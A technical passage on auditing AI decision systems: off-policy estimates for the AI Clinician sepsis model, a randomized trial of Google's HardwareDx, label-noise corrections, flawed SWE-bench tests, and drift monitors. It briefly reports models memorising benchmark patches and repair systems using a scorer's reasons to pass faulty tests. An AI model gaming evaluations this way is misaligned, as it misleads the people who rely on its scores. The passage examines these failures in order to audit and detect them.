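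The claimed benefit implies that better doses alone would prevent more than half of the deaths. An average of 84.5 on that scale corresponds to about 8% of patients dying, and 56.9 to about 22%. The conversion is rough, since 16.4% of the test patients actually died in hospital. Komorowski and colleagues wrote that attempts to develop new sepsis treatments had failed for 10 to 15 years.

They also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones. This could be true even if the recommendations were no better than the doctors' choices. Very sick patients often need large and changing doses, so their treatment is more likely to differ from any recommendation, and they are also more likely to die. *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance*, a study of a system for another disease, acknowledges the same weakness, that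 patients whose care agreed with the AI may have been better looked after in other ways.

Sepsis is especially difficult for off-policy evaluation because one patient's treatment involves many decisions. The weights for the separate steps multiply:

*w* = Π *π*(*a*ₜ | *x*ₜ) / *p*(*a*ₜ | *x*ₜ)

If a policy gives a single fixed recommendation at each step and doctors follow it half the time, only one patient in 8,192 will receive the whole recommended course over 13 steps. The few who do get very large weights, and everyone else gets a weight of zero. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020), which describes a successor, caps each patient's ratio at ten billion.

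Earlier in 2018, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues warned in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* that such estimates were unreliable for sepsis. Three of the coauthors also developed the AI Clinician. The group used records from the same hospital database to compare a learned policy with the doctors' policy, random treatment and no treatment. The median estimates were close together and most had a wide spread, so it was hard to tell which policy was best. The learned policy looked better than the doctors' under a doubly robust estimator, but not under one that used no outcome model.

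Gottesman and colleagues also found that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors nearly always treat these patients aggressively, and many die anyway. The record contains almost no untreated cases to compare them with, so the algorithm rated an option almost nobody had tried above treatments with known poor results. The recommendations were also unstable. When the researchers sorted patients into states again from different random starting points, the new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices.

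In 2019 Jeter and colleagues published a critique of the AI Clinician, in which their own analysis usually rated a policy of giving no drugs above the doctors' policy. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the weighting discards every patient who received a drug, leaving only the healthiest patients for evaluating the no-drug policy. They argued that the AI's policy didn't have this problem, because it recommended more vasopressors than doctors gave. They added that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time, and that Jeter and colleagues had used a different model and a much smaller group of patients.

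The reply correctly notes that the critique didn't reproduce the original system, but it also concedes that the estimator can rate an obviously dangerous policy above normal care. The estimate for the AI's own policy could still have the same bias, even though the AI recommends plenty of drugs. The support figure is also weaker than it looks, because an action with a propensity of 5%, repeated over three steps, would match only one patient in 8,000. Komorowski and colleagues agreed that the system was far from ready to direct treatment and needed testing on current patients.

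Some researchers then stopped using these estimates for sepsis. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) left them out, explaining that a policy of withholding treatment from critical patients could score very well. Patients who died despite treatment would get weights close to zero in the estimate for that policy.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has produced better algorithms but hasn't solved the problem of evaluation. *Smart Imitator*, from 2025, estimated that its best policy would reduce mortality from 21.36% under doctors to 11.87%. The effective sample size was 860 for that policy and 37,915 for the doctors' own. In the same comparison, four of the five older algorithms did worse than the doctors on the weighted estimate of policy value but better on estimated mortality.

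*From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) judged its policy by agreement with doctors and by other calculations on old records, since the researchers could not test it on live patients. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* found higher expected returns for its steroid policy in a second database, but that comparison was also retrospective and included only 372 patients. Although testing on a second database can show that a result doesn't depend on one hospital's practices, it can't remove a confounder that both hospitals failed to record.

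A system can also look better than it is if the policy it is compared with is weak. *ABC'S of AI* criticizes a study of when to start vasopressin, a drug used in septic shock, that compared its AI with simple rules, including one to start the drug 12 hours after shock began. The paper suggests six hours as a fairer rule, because current evidence favors starting earlier.

Researchers planned tests of the AI Clinician in working hospitals. Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP1* (2022) describes a passive evaluation. In a second study, *AI Clinician XP2*, researchers would ask doctors about the AI's doses. Its registry entry lists a planned enrollment of 64, an expected completion date of June 2023 and a status of "unknown". Both studies are observational, so even good results wouldn't show that the recommended doses save lives.

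### Assigning repairs at random

An A/B test assigns cases at random to the new policy or the old one, which removes hidden confounding. Servers with loose modules end up in both groups in similar proportions, whether or not anybody records the loose modules. The auditor also knows the propensities exactly, because the auditor set them.

In the memory example, a trial that randomly assigned 50 servers to each policy would be expected to produce 10 successes with "always reseat" and 26 with the old policy. The trial would reveal an error that 100,000 ordinary records would not correct.

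Wen and colleagues ran such a trial on Google's production machines. They randomly assigned machines to HardwareDx or the existing rules. HardwareDx served half of the machines with Nvidia H100 processors and 20% of those with one model of TPU, Google's own AI processor. The main outcome was the average time a machine spent in the loop of testing, diagnosis and repair before returning to service.

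An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. For the H100 machines this is 18.3 ± 14.9.

| Machines | Repair windows | Cut in mean repair time | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 225 | 18.3% | 7.6 points | 3.4% to 33.2% |
| TPU | 2,567 | 16.1% | 2.6 points | 11.0% to 21.2% |

Both intervals exclude zero. The TPU result is strong evidence that HardwareDx shortened repairs. The H100 result also suggests shorter repairs, but it is compatible with anything from almost no reduction in repair time to a reduction of a third. The higher estimate for H100 machines (18.3, versus 16.1 for TPUs) therefore doesn't show that the system works better on them.

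The H100 interval may also be too narrow. Wen and colleagues randomized machines but calculated the standard errors from repair windows, each covering one machine's time under repair. If a few machines failed several times each, windows from the same machine would resemble one another and contain less information than the same number of unrelated windows. The H100 interval would include zero if the standard error were about a quarter larger. For the TPU machines, the standard error would have to triple. An auditor should ask for the number of machines in each group and for standard errors calculated by machine.

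The two groups may also have affected each other. HardwareDx raised the share of H100 cases diagnosed automatically from 83.1% to 93.9%, which left fewer for expert technicians. If the same experts handled difficult cases from both groups, they would have had more time for the machines under the old rules, and the trial would understate the benefit of using HardwareDx everywhere. Assigning whole data centers at random would avoid this but would require many of them.

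Repair time is only one measure of whether a fix was appropriate. Wen and colleagues don't report how many parts each group used or how often repaired machines failed again. A system could shorten repairs by replacing parts that only needed reseating, and the average repair time would not show the waste. The trial also provides no direct evidence for the method used in the replay, because it tested a different method.

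Google was reporting on its own system, and Wen and colleagues say that security and confidentiality prevent them from releasing the hardware logs and maintenance records. Nobody outside the company can therefore check the exclusions, recalculate the intervals or look for groups of machines that did worse. An independent auditor with access to the records could do this without publishing them.

A randomized trial can still be too small to detect a worthwhile effect. Clinical Trials Arena reported on a trial that randomly assigned doctors to an AI tool for following a sepsis treatment standard. Compliance with the standard was 82.9% with the tool and 70.1% without it, but the trial found no significant effect on deaths within 30 days. It included only 301 patients. If about 20% of such patients die, the difference in death rates between two groups of 150 has a standard error of nearly 5 percentage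 points, so the trial could easily have missed a worthwhile reduction in deaths.

### When random assignment is unsafe

Random assignment is acceptable when informed people don't know which option is better and a bad result would be tolerable or reversible. Much server repair meets this standard. Even in sepsis treatment, researchers have randomly assigned patients to different blood pressure targets, because doctors were unsure which target was best.

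It would be unethical to withhold vasopressors from a patient in severe shock to test a policy that doctors have good reason to think is deadly. Similarly, a data center operator shouldn't test a repair at random if it could destroy the only copy of a customer's data or injure a technician. In medicine, patients' consent and ethics committee review also matter, and a favorable off-policy estimate can't replace either.

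A trial can often exclude dangerous options and still make a useful comparison. Technicians could rule out any repair they considered unsafe, and software could then choose at random among the rest. Each choice would have a known propensity, and the log would gradually include more cases of actions that technicians rarely take. The results would apply only to cases with at least two acceptable options. An operator could also introduce a system at one site after another in random order, and compare the sites that have it with those still waiting.

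If random assignment is impossible, the system can run silently, making recommendations on live cases without anyone acting on them. This can reveal missing data and absurd advice before they do harm. In the second AI Clinician study, according to MedPath, doctors would also say whether the recommended dose looked right, too high or too low, and whether they would intervene if a machine were about to give it automatically. Their answers would help to identify dangerous recommendations, but wouldn't measure what the dose would have done to the patient.

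Simulation can produce outcomes for actions that are too risky to try, because researchers can give the same simulated patient two different treatments. But the outcomes are only as good as the simulator, and *Medical world models* (2026) warns that a simulator learned from hospital records can amplify their biases. If nobody recorded why doctors withheld a drug, the simulated patients may do well without it because of the same error that made the weighted estimate look good. With servers, engineers can do better than simulation by loosening a module on a spare machine and trying both repairs to see which one works.

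## When the repair records or the tests are wrong

Replays and off-policy estimates both count an action as successful if a passed test follows it. But the record shows only the order of events, so someone still has to decide which of several actions deserves the credit, a problem researchers call credit assignment. Programmers have a similar problem when a test rejects a correct patch.

### How the wrong action gets the credit

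HardwareDx learned its estimates of success from a rule that counts every action in the round just before a passed test as a success and every earlier action as a failure. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this rule can reward useless actions and penalize useful ones.

When technicians change several parts at once, useless actions get credit for the repair. In the earlier example, technicians reseated three memory modules, but only one was loose. If technicians always swap a module and replace a cable together, a model may give each action a 90% chance of success, and an auditor can't tell from those estimates whether the server needs both repairs or only one.

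The rule penalizes useful actions when a server has two faults, such as a failing module and a bad cable. If technicians swap the module first, the server fails the test again because of the cable, and the swap is recorded as a failure. They then replace the cable, and the server passes. If technicians start with the module in half of these cases and the cable in the other half, each repair will have a recorded success rate of 50%, even though every server needed both. The replication rate has a similar weakness because it is based only on the actions in the last round.

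Faults that go away by themselves make even a useful repair look more effective than it is. If 30% of servers with a certain timeout error would pass their next test without any repair, a repair that fixes half of the rest will appear to work 65% of the time.

Technicians also record some actions wrongly, which distorts the figures for rare actions most. Suppose 700 of 1,000 module swaps succeed and two contact cleanings both fail. If technicians log ten of the swaps as cleanings, and seven of those ten succeeded, the record shows 12 cleanings with seven successes, a rate of 58% for an action that has never worked. The rate for swaps stays at 70%. Cleanings also now make up 1.2% of the logged repairs, which is above the propensity threshold of 0.01 in the earlier example. Wen and colleagues mention wrongly recorded actions as one reason their model can rate a rare action too highly.

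### Asking experts instead

For the live trial, HardwareDx relied on expert labels. An expert read the full history of a case and the repair guidelines for the failed tests, then marked the components that technicians should work on. Labeling cases this way avoids the crude rule about the last round, but it takes many months for each new type of machine. Google had 5,236 labeled cases for one established AI processor, about one for every 21 recorded repair episodes, and 245 for a newer processor.

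Expert labels contain errors too. Wen and colleagues describe labeling as prone to noise and ambiguity. For example, when several parts are reseated at once, even an expert may be unable to tell which one was at fault. The expert also marks what technicians ought to touch, which is a judgment rather than an observation of the fault. A high score against these labels shows only that a system agrees with the experts, so an auditor also needs to know how often the experts are right.

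### What wrong labels do to a score

For a yes-or-no question, such as whether memory module 3 is faulty, the effect of wrong labels is easy to calculate. Let *p* be the system's true accuracy and *e* the share of wrong labels. The system agrees with the label when both are right or both are wrong, so if their errors are independent,

observed accuracy = *p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e*

With *p* = 0.95 and *e* = 0.10, this is 0.855 + 0.005 = 0.86. The audit shows a system that is wrong in 14% of cases, when it is really wrong in 5%. If the auditor knows *e*, the calculation also works in reverse:

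*p* = (observed accuracy − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*)

This gives (0.86 − 0.10) / 0.80, or 0.95 again. The result depends heavily on *e*. An auditor who believed that only 5% of the labels were wrong would get 0.90.

The inverse fails when the system has learned the same errors from the same records. Suppose technicians replace a working module whenever they replace a certain cable, and the records credit both replacements with the fix. A system trained on these records will recommend both, and the audit will count the unnecessary module replacement as correct. The table shows a system that is right in 95% of the correctly labeled cases when 10% of all labels are wrong.

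| Share of wrong labels the system repeats | Observed accuracy | True accuracy | Result of the inverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent errors) | 86.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| 25% | 88.0% | 93.0% | 97.5% |
| 50% | 90.5% | 90.5% | 100.6% |
| 100% | 95.5% | 85.5% | 106.9% |

As the system repeats more of the errors, its true accuracy falls and its observed accuracy rises. An auditor comparing the systems in the first and last rows would choose the worse one. A result above 100% is a warning that the errors aren't independent or that the estimate of *e* is too high, but the 97.5% in the second row looks believable.

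On H100 machines, HardwareDx reached a job-level accuracy of 96.9% against the labels. If a system's errors are independent of the labeling errors, it can't score above 1 − *e*, where *e* is the share of labels that are wrong. So either fewer than about 3% of the labels were wrong or the model had learned some of the experts' mistakes. The second explanation is plausible because the training and test cases came from the same labeling process. Wen and colleagues don't report how often two experts agreed, which would help show which explanation is right.

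### Estimating which labels are wrong

A single error rate can hide the fact that one kind of mistake is much more common than another. A class-dependent noise matrix gives a separate rate for each. In this invented example, technicians often swap sound modules, so the record marks many of them as faulty:

| True state of the module | Recorded as faulty | Recorded as sound |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 95% | 5% |
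| Sound | 15% | 85% |

Suppose 200 of 1,000 servers have a faulty module. The record will show 310 faulty modules, of which 190 are faulty and 120 are working. A perfect system, which recommends a swap for exactly the 200 faulty modules, will seem to miss 120 of the 310, or 39%.

To correct for this, the auditor first has experts establish the true state of the module in a sample of cases and calculates the four rates. The auditor then divides the remaining cases by what the system recommended and looks up the share recorded as faulty in each group. If that share is *r*, the share that is really faulty is

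*f* = (*r* − 0.15) / (0.95 − 0.15)

Where the system recommended a swap, *r* is 190/200, or 0.95, and *f* is 1. In the other 800 cases, *r* is 120/800, or 0.15, and *f* is 0. The correction shows that the system was right every time.

The main difficulty is collecting a sample with enough faulty and enough sound modules to give reliable rates. The method also assumes that the rates are the same in every group. If unnecessary swaps are most common in servers with a bad cable, and those are the servers for which the system wrongly recommends swaps, the correction will make the system look better than it is. Very noisy records also magnify sampling error in *r*. If the record marked 60% of faulty modules and 40% of sound ones as faulty, the auditor would have to divide by 0.20, which multiplies the error by five.

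The matrix corrects totals but doesn't identify the wrong labels. Confident learning does, by looking for cases where a model's predicted probabilities disagree strongly with the recorded label:

1. Divide the record into, say, five parts. Train a model on four of them and have it predict the fifth, then repeat until every case has a prediction from a model that never saw its label.
2. For each label, average the predicted probability of that label over the cases that have it. Suppose this gives 0.80 for "faulty" and 0.90 for "sound".
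3. Use these averages as thresholds. A module recorded as faulty, but with a predicted probability of 0.96 of being sound, exceeds the threshold for "sound" and becomes a suspect.
4. Count the suspects for each pair of labels, which gives an estimate of the noise matrix without a separate expert sample.
5. Have experts review the suspects, starting with the strongest disagreements.

If the method flags 100 of 1,000 cases as suspect, experts have only those 100 to review. It is good at finding scattered mistakes, such as a swap logged on the wrong server. It tends to miss habitual mistakes, because the model learns them and confidently predicts the same wrong label. It can also flag a correct label on an unusual fault. Auditors should therefore never delete suspect cases without review, since that would remove difficult cases and raise the system's score. The predictions also should not come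 from the system under audit, because its own mistakes would then affect which labels are flagged.

### Labeling the same case more than once

Having several experts label each case separately shows how far the labels depend on who made them. Simple agreement can mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

*κ* = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*)

Here *A* is the share of cases on which two experts agree, and *C* is the share on which they would agree by chance. If each expert marks the module as faulty in 20% of cases, chance agreement is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.68. If they actually agree on 90% of cases, kappa is 0.22/0.32, or about 0.69, which is lower than 90% because kappa corrects for chance agreement.

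Labeling is slow. The annotators for *LongRCA Bench* (2026), who searched the long logs of failed AI agents for the step that caused the failure, typically needed 30 to 40 minutes per case. At 35 minutes per label, three labels for each of 1,000 cases would take 1,750 hours, about a year's work for one person. *LongRCA Bench* also includes a check that any auditor could copy. For 294 cases with more than one label, it repeatedly picked one person's label at random for each case and rescored six methods each time. If the ranking changes with the choice of annotator, the labels aren't good enough to rank the methods.

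Experts can agree on a wrong label, especially if they started from the same evidence. For *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (2026), three reliability engineers labeled each case without seeing one another's answers, and a senior engineer settled disagreements. But all three reviewed candidate evidence that software had already selected, so if the software left out an important log entry, they could all easily miss it.

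Language models can do the labeling much more cheaply. *ReCast* (2026) used three of them, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, to find the step that caused each of 1,496 failed agent runs. The valid answers were unanimous in 766 cases, and two of the three models agreed in another 346. The remaining 384, about a quarter, went to manual review. This lets reviewers focus on the disputed cases, but models trained on similar text may make the same mistake, which nobody would then check. Manually reviewing a random sample of the unanimous cases would give an estimate of how often that happens.

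### Golden sets

A golden set is a small set of cases whose correct answers experts have checked. Google's golden set consisted of recent, expert-filtered repair histories chosen to represent the most common hardware problems.

Auditors can use a golden set to estimate the error rate of the whole record, but it is usually better to score the system directly on the golden set. Suppose experts recheck 200 recorded cases and find 20 wrong labels. The estimate of *e* is 10%, with an approximate 95% interval from 6% to 14%. If the system's observed accuracy is 86%, the inverse formula gives a true accuracy anywhere between 91% and 100%. If auditors instead score the system against the experts' labels for those 200 cases and it gets 190 right, its accuracy is 95%, give or take 3 percentage points. Direct scoring also doesn't require the system's errors to be independent of the record's errors.

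The size of the set limits how well it can test for rare faults. A fault that accounts for 1% of cases will turn up about twice in 200, and it may not turn up at all in a set of common problems like Google's. If experts drop every case they can't resolve, the set will also be easier than the work technicians face. If a developer keeps adjusting a system until it does well on the same 200 cases, its score on them becomes less informative.

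Experts who only read the record can't recover facts that nobody wrote down. A data center can recover some of those facts by testing the parts that technicians removed. If a discarded module runs without errors on a test bench for several days, the server probably didn't need a new one, although reseating the old one may still have helped. Testing takes bench time and can miss intermittent faults, but it gives the auditor evidence that doesn't depend on the log.

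### Planted faults with misleading labels

In most benchmarks for cloud failures, researchers run a program made of many small services that call one another, damage one service, and test whether a system can find the fault. Planting the fault seems to solve the labeling problem, because the researchers know what they broke.

The label is still misleading if the planted fault had no effect. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark*, examined 737 cases from widely used public collections. In 18% of them, no service showed pronounced symptoms, so a system could do little more than guess. In another 68%, only the damaged service showed pronounced symptoms, which made the answer easy to find. A crude rule that picked the service with the most alerts matched or beat published methods on several of these collections.

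Labels can also be missing. Fang and colleagues left out GAIA, a collection of over 1,000 cases, because many planted faults appeared in its logs but only a small subset had labels. A system that correctly named an unlabeled fault could lose marks for it.

For their own benchmark they planted 9,152 faults and kept only the 1,430 that measurably slowed or broke users' requests. On those faults, eleven existing methods named the right service first in 21% of cases on average, and the best did so in 37%. The filter removes faults that had no effect, but it also removes real faults whose harm is too slight to measure. As a different precaution, each fault in the multi-dataset benchmark was planted several times before it was accepted. The labels in that benchmark describe both the command that caused the damage and what an expert should be able to see in the data.

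Even a correct label can't show whether a system had good reasons for its answer. According to *DataTrace* (2026), the developers of another benchmark, OpenRCA 2.0, found that a large share of correct diagnoses were not properly grounded in the evidence. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) therefore labels the evidence as well as the cause. For each case, it lists the findings a diagnosis needs, the order in which some must come, and the sets of data that can establish each one. This makes lucky guesses easier to detect, but a sound diagnosis will lose marks if it follows a route the annotators didn't anticipate.

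### Tests that reject correct fixes

In software, tests often replace expert labels. SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, measures how well AI models repair real faults from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the original fault report and the code from before the repair. Its patch must pass tests that failed before the original repair and passed after it, along with tests that check for regressions. The model can't see any of these tests.

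Many of the tests in SWE-bench were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of its problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. These 500 problems were in effect a golden set, and developers widely used them to compare coding models.

It still contained many errors. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, the ones that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. OpenAI concluded that at least 59.4% of the 138 had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. Its detailed breakdown is slightly broader, because it also covers faults in the problem descriptions:

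- 35.5% had tests that demanded details of the original patch that a correct fix didn't need. One problem, for example, required a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned.
- 18.8% had tests for things the description didn't ask for. One original patch had fixed three faults, and its tests covered all three, but the model received a description of only one.
- 5.1% had other problems.

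The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, which were selected because they were hard for o3. Unfair tests make a problem harder, so the selection overrepresents them. The flawed problems found number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. The audit would also miss most tests lenient enough to accept wrong patches, because o3 would usually have passed them.

Some models had also seen the answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original patch or details of the problem text for some tasks, and that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks OpenAI considered almost impossible. This resembles a repair system that has learned the errors in its own records. A model can pass the test by remembering the name `get_annotation`, but fails if it only repairs the fault.

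OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in its place. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, posted a day later, describes how one person audited 100 randomly chosen tasks with help from Anthropic's Claude. Many of the tests barely checked the required function. In one task, the number 3 was missing from a list containing 5, 3.14159 and 4, but the test expected the answer that it was not missing, so a model had to get it wrong to pass.

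OpenAI later audited the 731 public tasks itself and withdrew its recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents then examined these tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and judged 200 broken (27.4% of the 731). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. The two reviews differed most on lenient tests, which the engineers named as the most common problem in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in 4.1%. Neither group reviewed the other 445 tasks in the same depth, so both may have missed some broken tasks.

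Broken tasks may also inflate results. If every broken task rejected all correct fixes, a model without inside knowledge could pass at most about 70%. But the best pass rate had reached 80.3%, so models must have passed some of the broken tasks, either because the tests were lenient or because the models guessed the missing details or remembered the original patch.

OpenAI conducted both audits and competes on these benchmarks. It chose the 138 problems based on its own model's failures and used agents built on its own software to review SWE-bench Pro. The published examples are convincing, and the independent audit found similar faults, but neither confirms the exact percentages. To confirm them, outside engineers would need to review a random sample of tasks, including those that models pass.

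The scoring method can also change how repair systems rank. *AuditRepairBench* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared 60 AI repair systems under two scoring methods, with the tasks and the systems unchanged. The two rankings ordered about 13% of all pairs of systems differently, and changes to the top three involved seven systems. Four of those seven used information from the scoring method, such as a judge's written reasons, to choose among their own candidate patches. Blocking that information reduced the four systems' shifts in rank by 3.2 to 4.5 places. A system that uses such information can learn to satisfy a faulty test without getting better at repairs, so an auditor should withhold the scorer's output from the system and check the result with a second scorer that the system has never used.

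## Detecting that new cases differ from the records

A system that does well on accurate records and sound tests can still give bad advice once servers unlike those in the records start to fail. An auditor wants to detect this change within days, but the outcomes that would prove it can take much longer. Although a server passes or fails its next test within hours, a slowly failing module may take weeks to cause trouble again.

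### Four kinds of change

Suppose a system advises on servers that fail with memory errors, and chooses between rebooting the server, reseating the module and swapping it. Four things can change:

| Change | Example | Visible without outcomes? |
|---|---|---|
| New kinds of input | A new server model reports temperatures and messages that older ones never did | Yes, in the test results |
| New mix of faults | A batch of modules with weak clips makes loose modules three times as common | Partly, if each fault still looks the same |
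| Changed link between symptom and right action | A new supplier's modules give the same error when they are worn out as the old ones gave when they were loose | No |
| New mix of recommended actions | The system recommends swaps in 40% of cases instead of 20% | Yes, in the system's log |

Statisticians have names for some of the ways new cases can differ from the records. *Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) defines covariate shift as a change in the inputs that leaves the right answer for each input the same. Label shift is a change in how common each answer is, while the cases with each answer look the same as before. A change in the link between symptom and right action is usually called concept drift.

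Concept drift is the hardest to notice because the test results and recommendations can stay the same. If the test results don't show who supplied a module, servers with a new supplier's modules look like the old ones, and the system keeps recommending reseats. Only a fall in the share of servers that pass afterward reveals the problem. A change in the mix of recommended actions is easy to see but has several possible causes, including an unannounced update to the system.

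Software can also start to record the same servers differently. The Google update that added a prefix to a familiar error message changed only its wording, from "gpu-pcie-bus-error" to "nvfdpilot-gpu-pcie-bus-error". HardwareDx uses a language model to turn each message into a list of numbers, so that similar wording gives similar numbers. Wen and colleagues report a similarity of 0.89 between the two names, out of a maximum of 1, which lets the system apply what it learned under the old name. Similar wording doesn't guarantee similar meaning, though, since "above limit" and "below limit" differ by one word. An auditor can rename the message in some old cases and check that the recommendations stay the same.

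Banks have a similar problem with credit scores. In *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) describe a score that treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. If a new lender looks up everyone for marketing, every customer gains an enquiry and seems riskier, although their finances haven't changed. They warn that the usual monitors can't distinguish this from a real change in the customers.

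### HardwareDx on new machines

Google's H200 machines show how much a new generation of hardware can reduce accuracy. Wen and colleagues pretrained HardwareDx on data from the older H100 machines and then adjusted it as H200 data came in. They compared it with an earlier model that had no pretraining and with Google's hand-written rules. The scores are for job accuracy, which judges a whole repair job instead of each part:

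| System | At hardware release | Four months later |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 0.521 | 0.749 |
| Hand-written rules | 0.596 | not reported |
| Pretrained HardwareDx | 0.722 | 0.942 |

Pretraining helped a great deal, but the new system was still wrong in about 28% of jobs at release, compared with 6% four months later. An auditor who had relied on its 96.9% accuracy for H100 machines would have expected an error rate of about 3%. Wen and colleagues describe the system as ready for production before the hardware's release. That is reasonable if the alternative is rules that get 40% of jobs wrong, but it doesn't mean technicians could follow the advice without checking it.

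The comparison with the rules is probably fair to the rules. Google couldn't rerun old versions of them, so the score uses their recommendations from the time of each repair, which reflect any improvements engineers made after the release. However, the figures have no error margins and don't separate the benefit of four months of H200 data from that of other improvements to the model in the same period.

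### Comparing new cases with old ones

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of measurements could plausibly come from the same source. For a single reading, such as the highest temperature in each failed test, an auditor can use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every temperature, the auditor works out the share of old cases at or below it and the share of new cases at or below it, then takes the largest gap between the two:

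*D* = max |*F*_old(*x*) − *F*_new(*x*)|

If nothing has changed between *n* old and *m* new cases, *D* exceeds 1.36 √((*n* + *m*)/(*nm*)) only about 5% of the time. That limit is 6.1 percentage points with 1,000 cases in each set, but only 0.6 points with 100,000 in each, so a difference too small to affect any repair would trigger the alarm. Du Pisanie and colleagues identify this as a general weakness of classical tests on large samples.

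An auditor who tests 200 readings separately at the 5% level should expect about ten false alarms if nothing has changed. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less but makes each test less sensitive.

A classifier trained to tell old cases from new can examine all the readings at once:

1. Take equal numbers of old and new cases and label each one "old" or "new".
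2. Train a model to predict the label from the test results, using half of the cases.
3. Measure its accuracy on the other half.

If nothing has changed, the classifier can only guess and will be right about half the time. With 400 cases in the second half, the standard error is 2.5 points, so an accuracy above 55% is good evidence of a change. The classifier can find combinations that tests of one variable at a time miss, such as hot modules with unusually few errors. It will also use trivial differences, so the auditor has to remove dates and serial numbers first. The renamed error message would let it classify every case containing the message correctly.

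For a short list of categories, such as recommended actions, the most common monitor is the population stability index. du Pisanie and colleagues call it something of an industry standard in credit scoring. If *q* is the old share of each category and *p* the new one,

PSI = Σ (*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ) ln(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ)

Suppose a system used to recommend a reboot in 50% of cases, a reseat in 30% and a swap in 20%, and now recommends them in 30%, 30% and 40%:

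| Action | Old share | New share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reboot | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.20 × ln(0.6) = 0.102 |
| Reseat | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Swap | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 × ln(2) = 0.139 |

The index is about 0.24. Analysts usually treat a value below 0.1 as no real change and a value above 0.25 as a major one, so a doubling of memory swaps would fall just short of major. Du Pisanie and colleagues note that such rules of thumb are hard to justify statistically. They ignore the number of cases, for example. With only 20 repairs, chance alone would push the index above 0.1 in roughly a third of samples, while with 100 repairs it would push the index above 0.06 only about 5% of the time.

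An auditor can set a better limit by simulation, drawing many samples from the old mix, each as large as the set of new cases, and calculating the index for each to see how high it goes by chance. The limit should also reflect the cost of the change, because the index gives the same weight to a rise in cheap reboots as to an equal rise in expensive swaps.

The index also becomes infinite when a category is empty in one of the two periods, such as when a system recommends an action for the first time. A new action deserves a separate alarm anyway. The overall mix of actions can stay the same while the system recommends swaps for the wrong servers, so the auditor should also calculate the index for each main symptom.

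### Estimating a new mix of faults

If the faults look the same as before but have become more or less common, the auditor can estimate the new mix from the system's outputs. Suppose that, on old cases with known answers, a system called 90% of loose modules loose and also called 20% of the other modules loose. If *r* is the share of new modules it calls loose, the share that really are loose is

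*f* = (*r* − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20)

The correction for label noise uses the same arithmetic. When 60% of modules were loose, the system called 62% loose. If it now calls 34% loose, the real share, *f*, is 0.20, so the real share has fallen by 40 points although the system's output fell by only 28. With more than two faults, the auditor puts the old rates in a table *C*, in which each column shows how the system classified one fault, and solves *r* = *Cf* for *f*, which now lists the share of each fault.

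The estimate fails if a new kind of fault appears. Suppose 30% of the new cases have a fault that is new to the system, which always labels it a loose module, while the rest have the old mix of faults. The system then labels 73.4% of the cases as loose modules, and the formula gives a true share of 76% when it is actually 42%.

### Checking every day

If an auditor runs a test every day at the 5% level and the daily results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 51% after two weeks and 99% after 90 days. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, points out that any ordinary test repeated indefinitely will eventually raise an alarm about a stable model.

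One solution is to fix the number of checks in advance and divide the error level among them. *Deciding When to Decide* (2026) does this in a monitor that raises an alarm when the decision in use is no longer good enough. With a total error level of 0.05 and weekly checks for a year, each check would use a level of 0.05/52, or about 0.001. The error guarantee holds only through the last planned check.

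A betting test has no such limit. The auditor starts with an imaginary 1 dollar and bets on each new case that things have got worse. If servers normally fail their next test 30% of the time, and *y* is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, the money after *n* servers is

*M* = Π [1 + *λ*ᵢ(*y*ᵢ − 0.30)]

The auditor must choose the size of the bet, *λ*, before seeing the result. With *λ* = 1, each failure multiplies the money by 1.7 and each pass multiplies it by 0.7. If the failure rate is still 30%, the average multiplier is 0.3 × 1.7 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 1, so the auditor has no expected gain. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 dollars is then at most 1/20, or 5%, however often the auditor checks. If the failure rate rises to 50%, the money typically reaches 20 dollars after about 35 servers.

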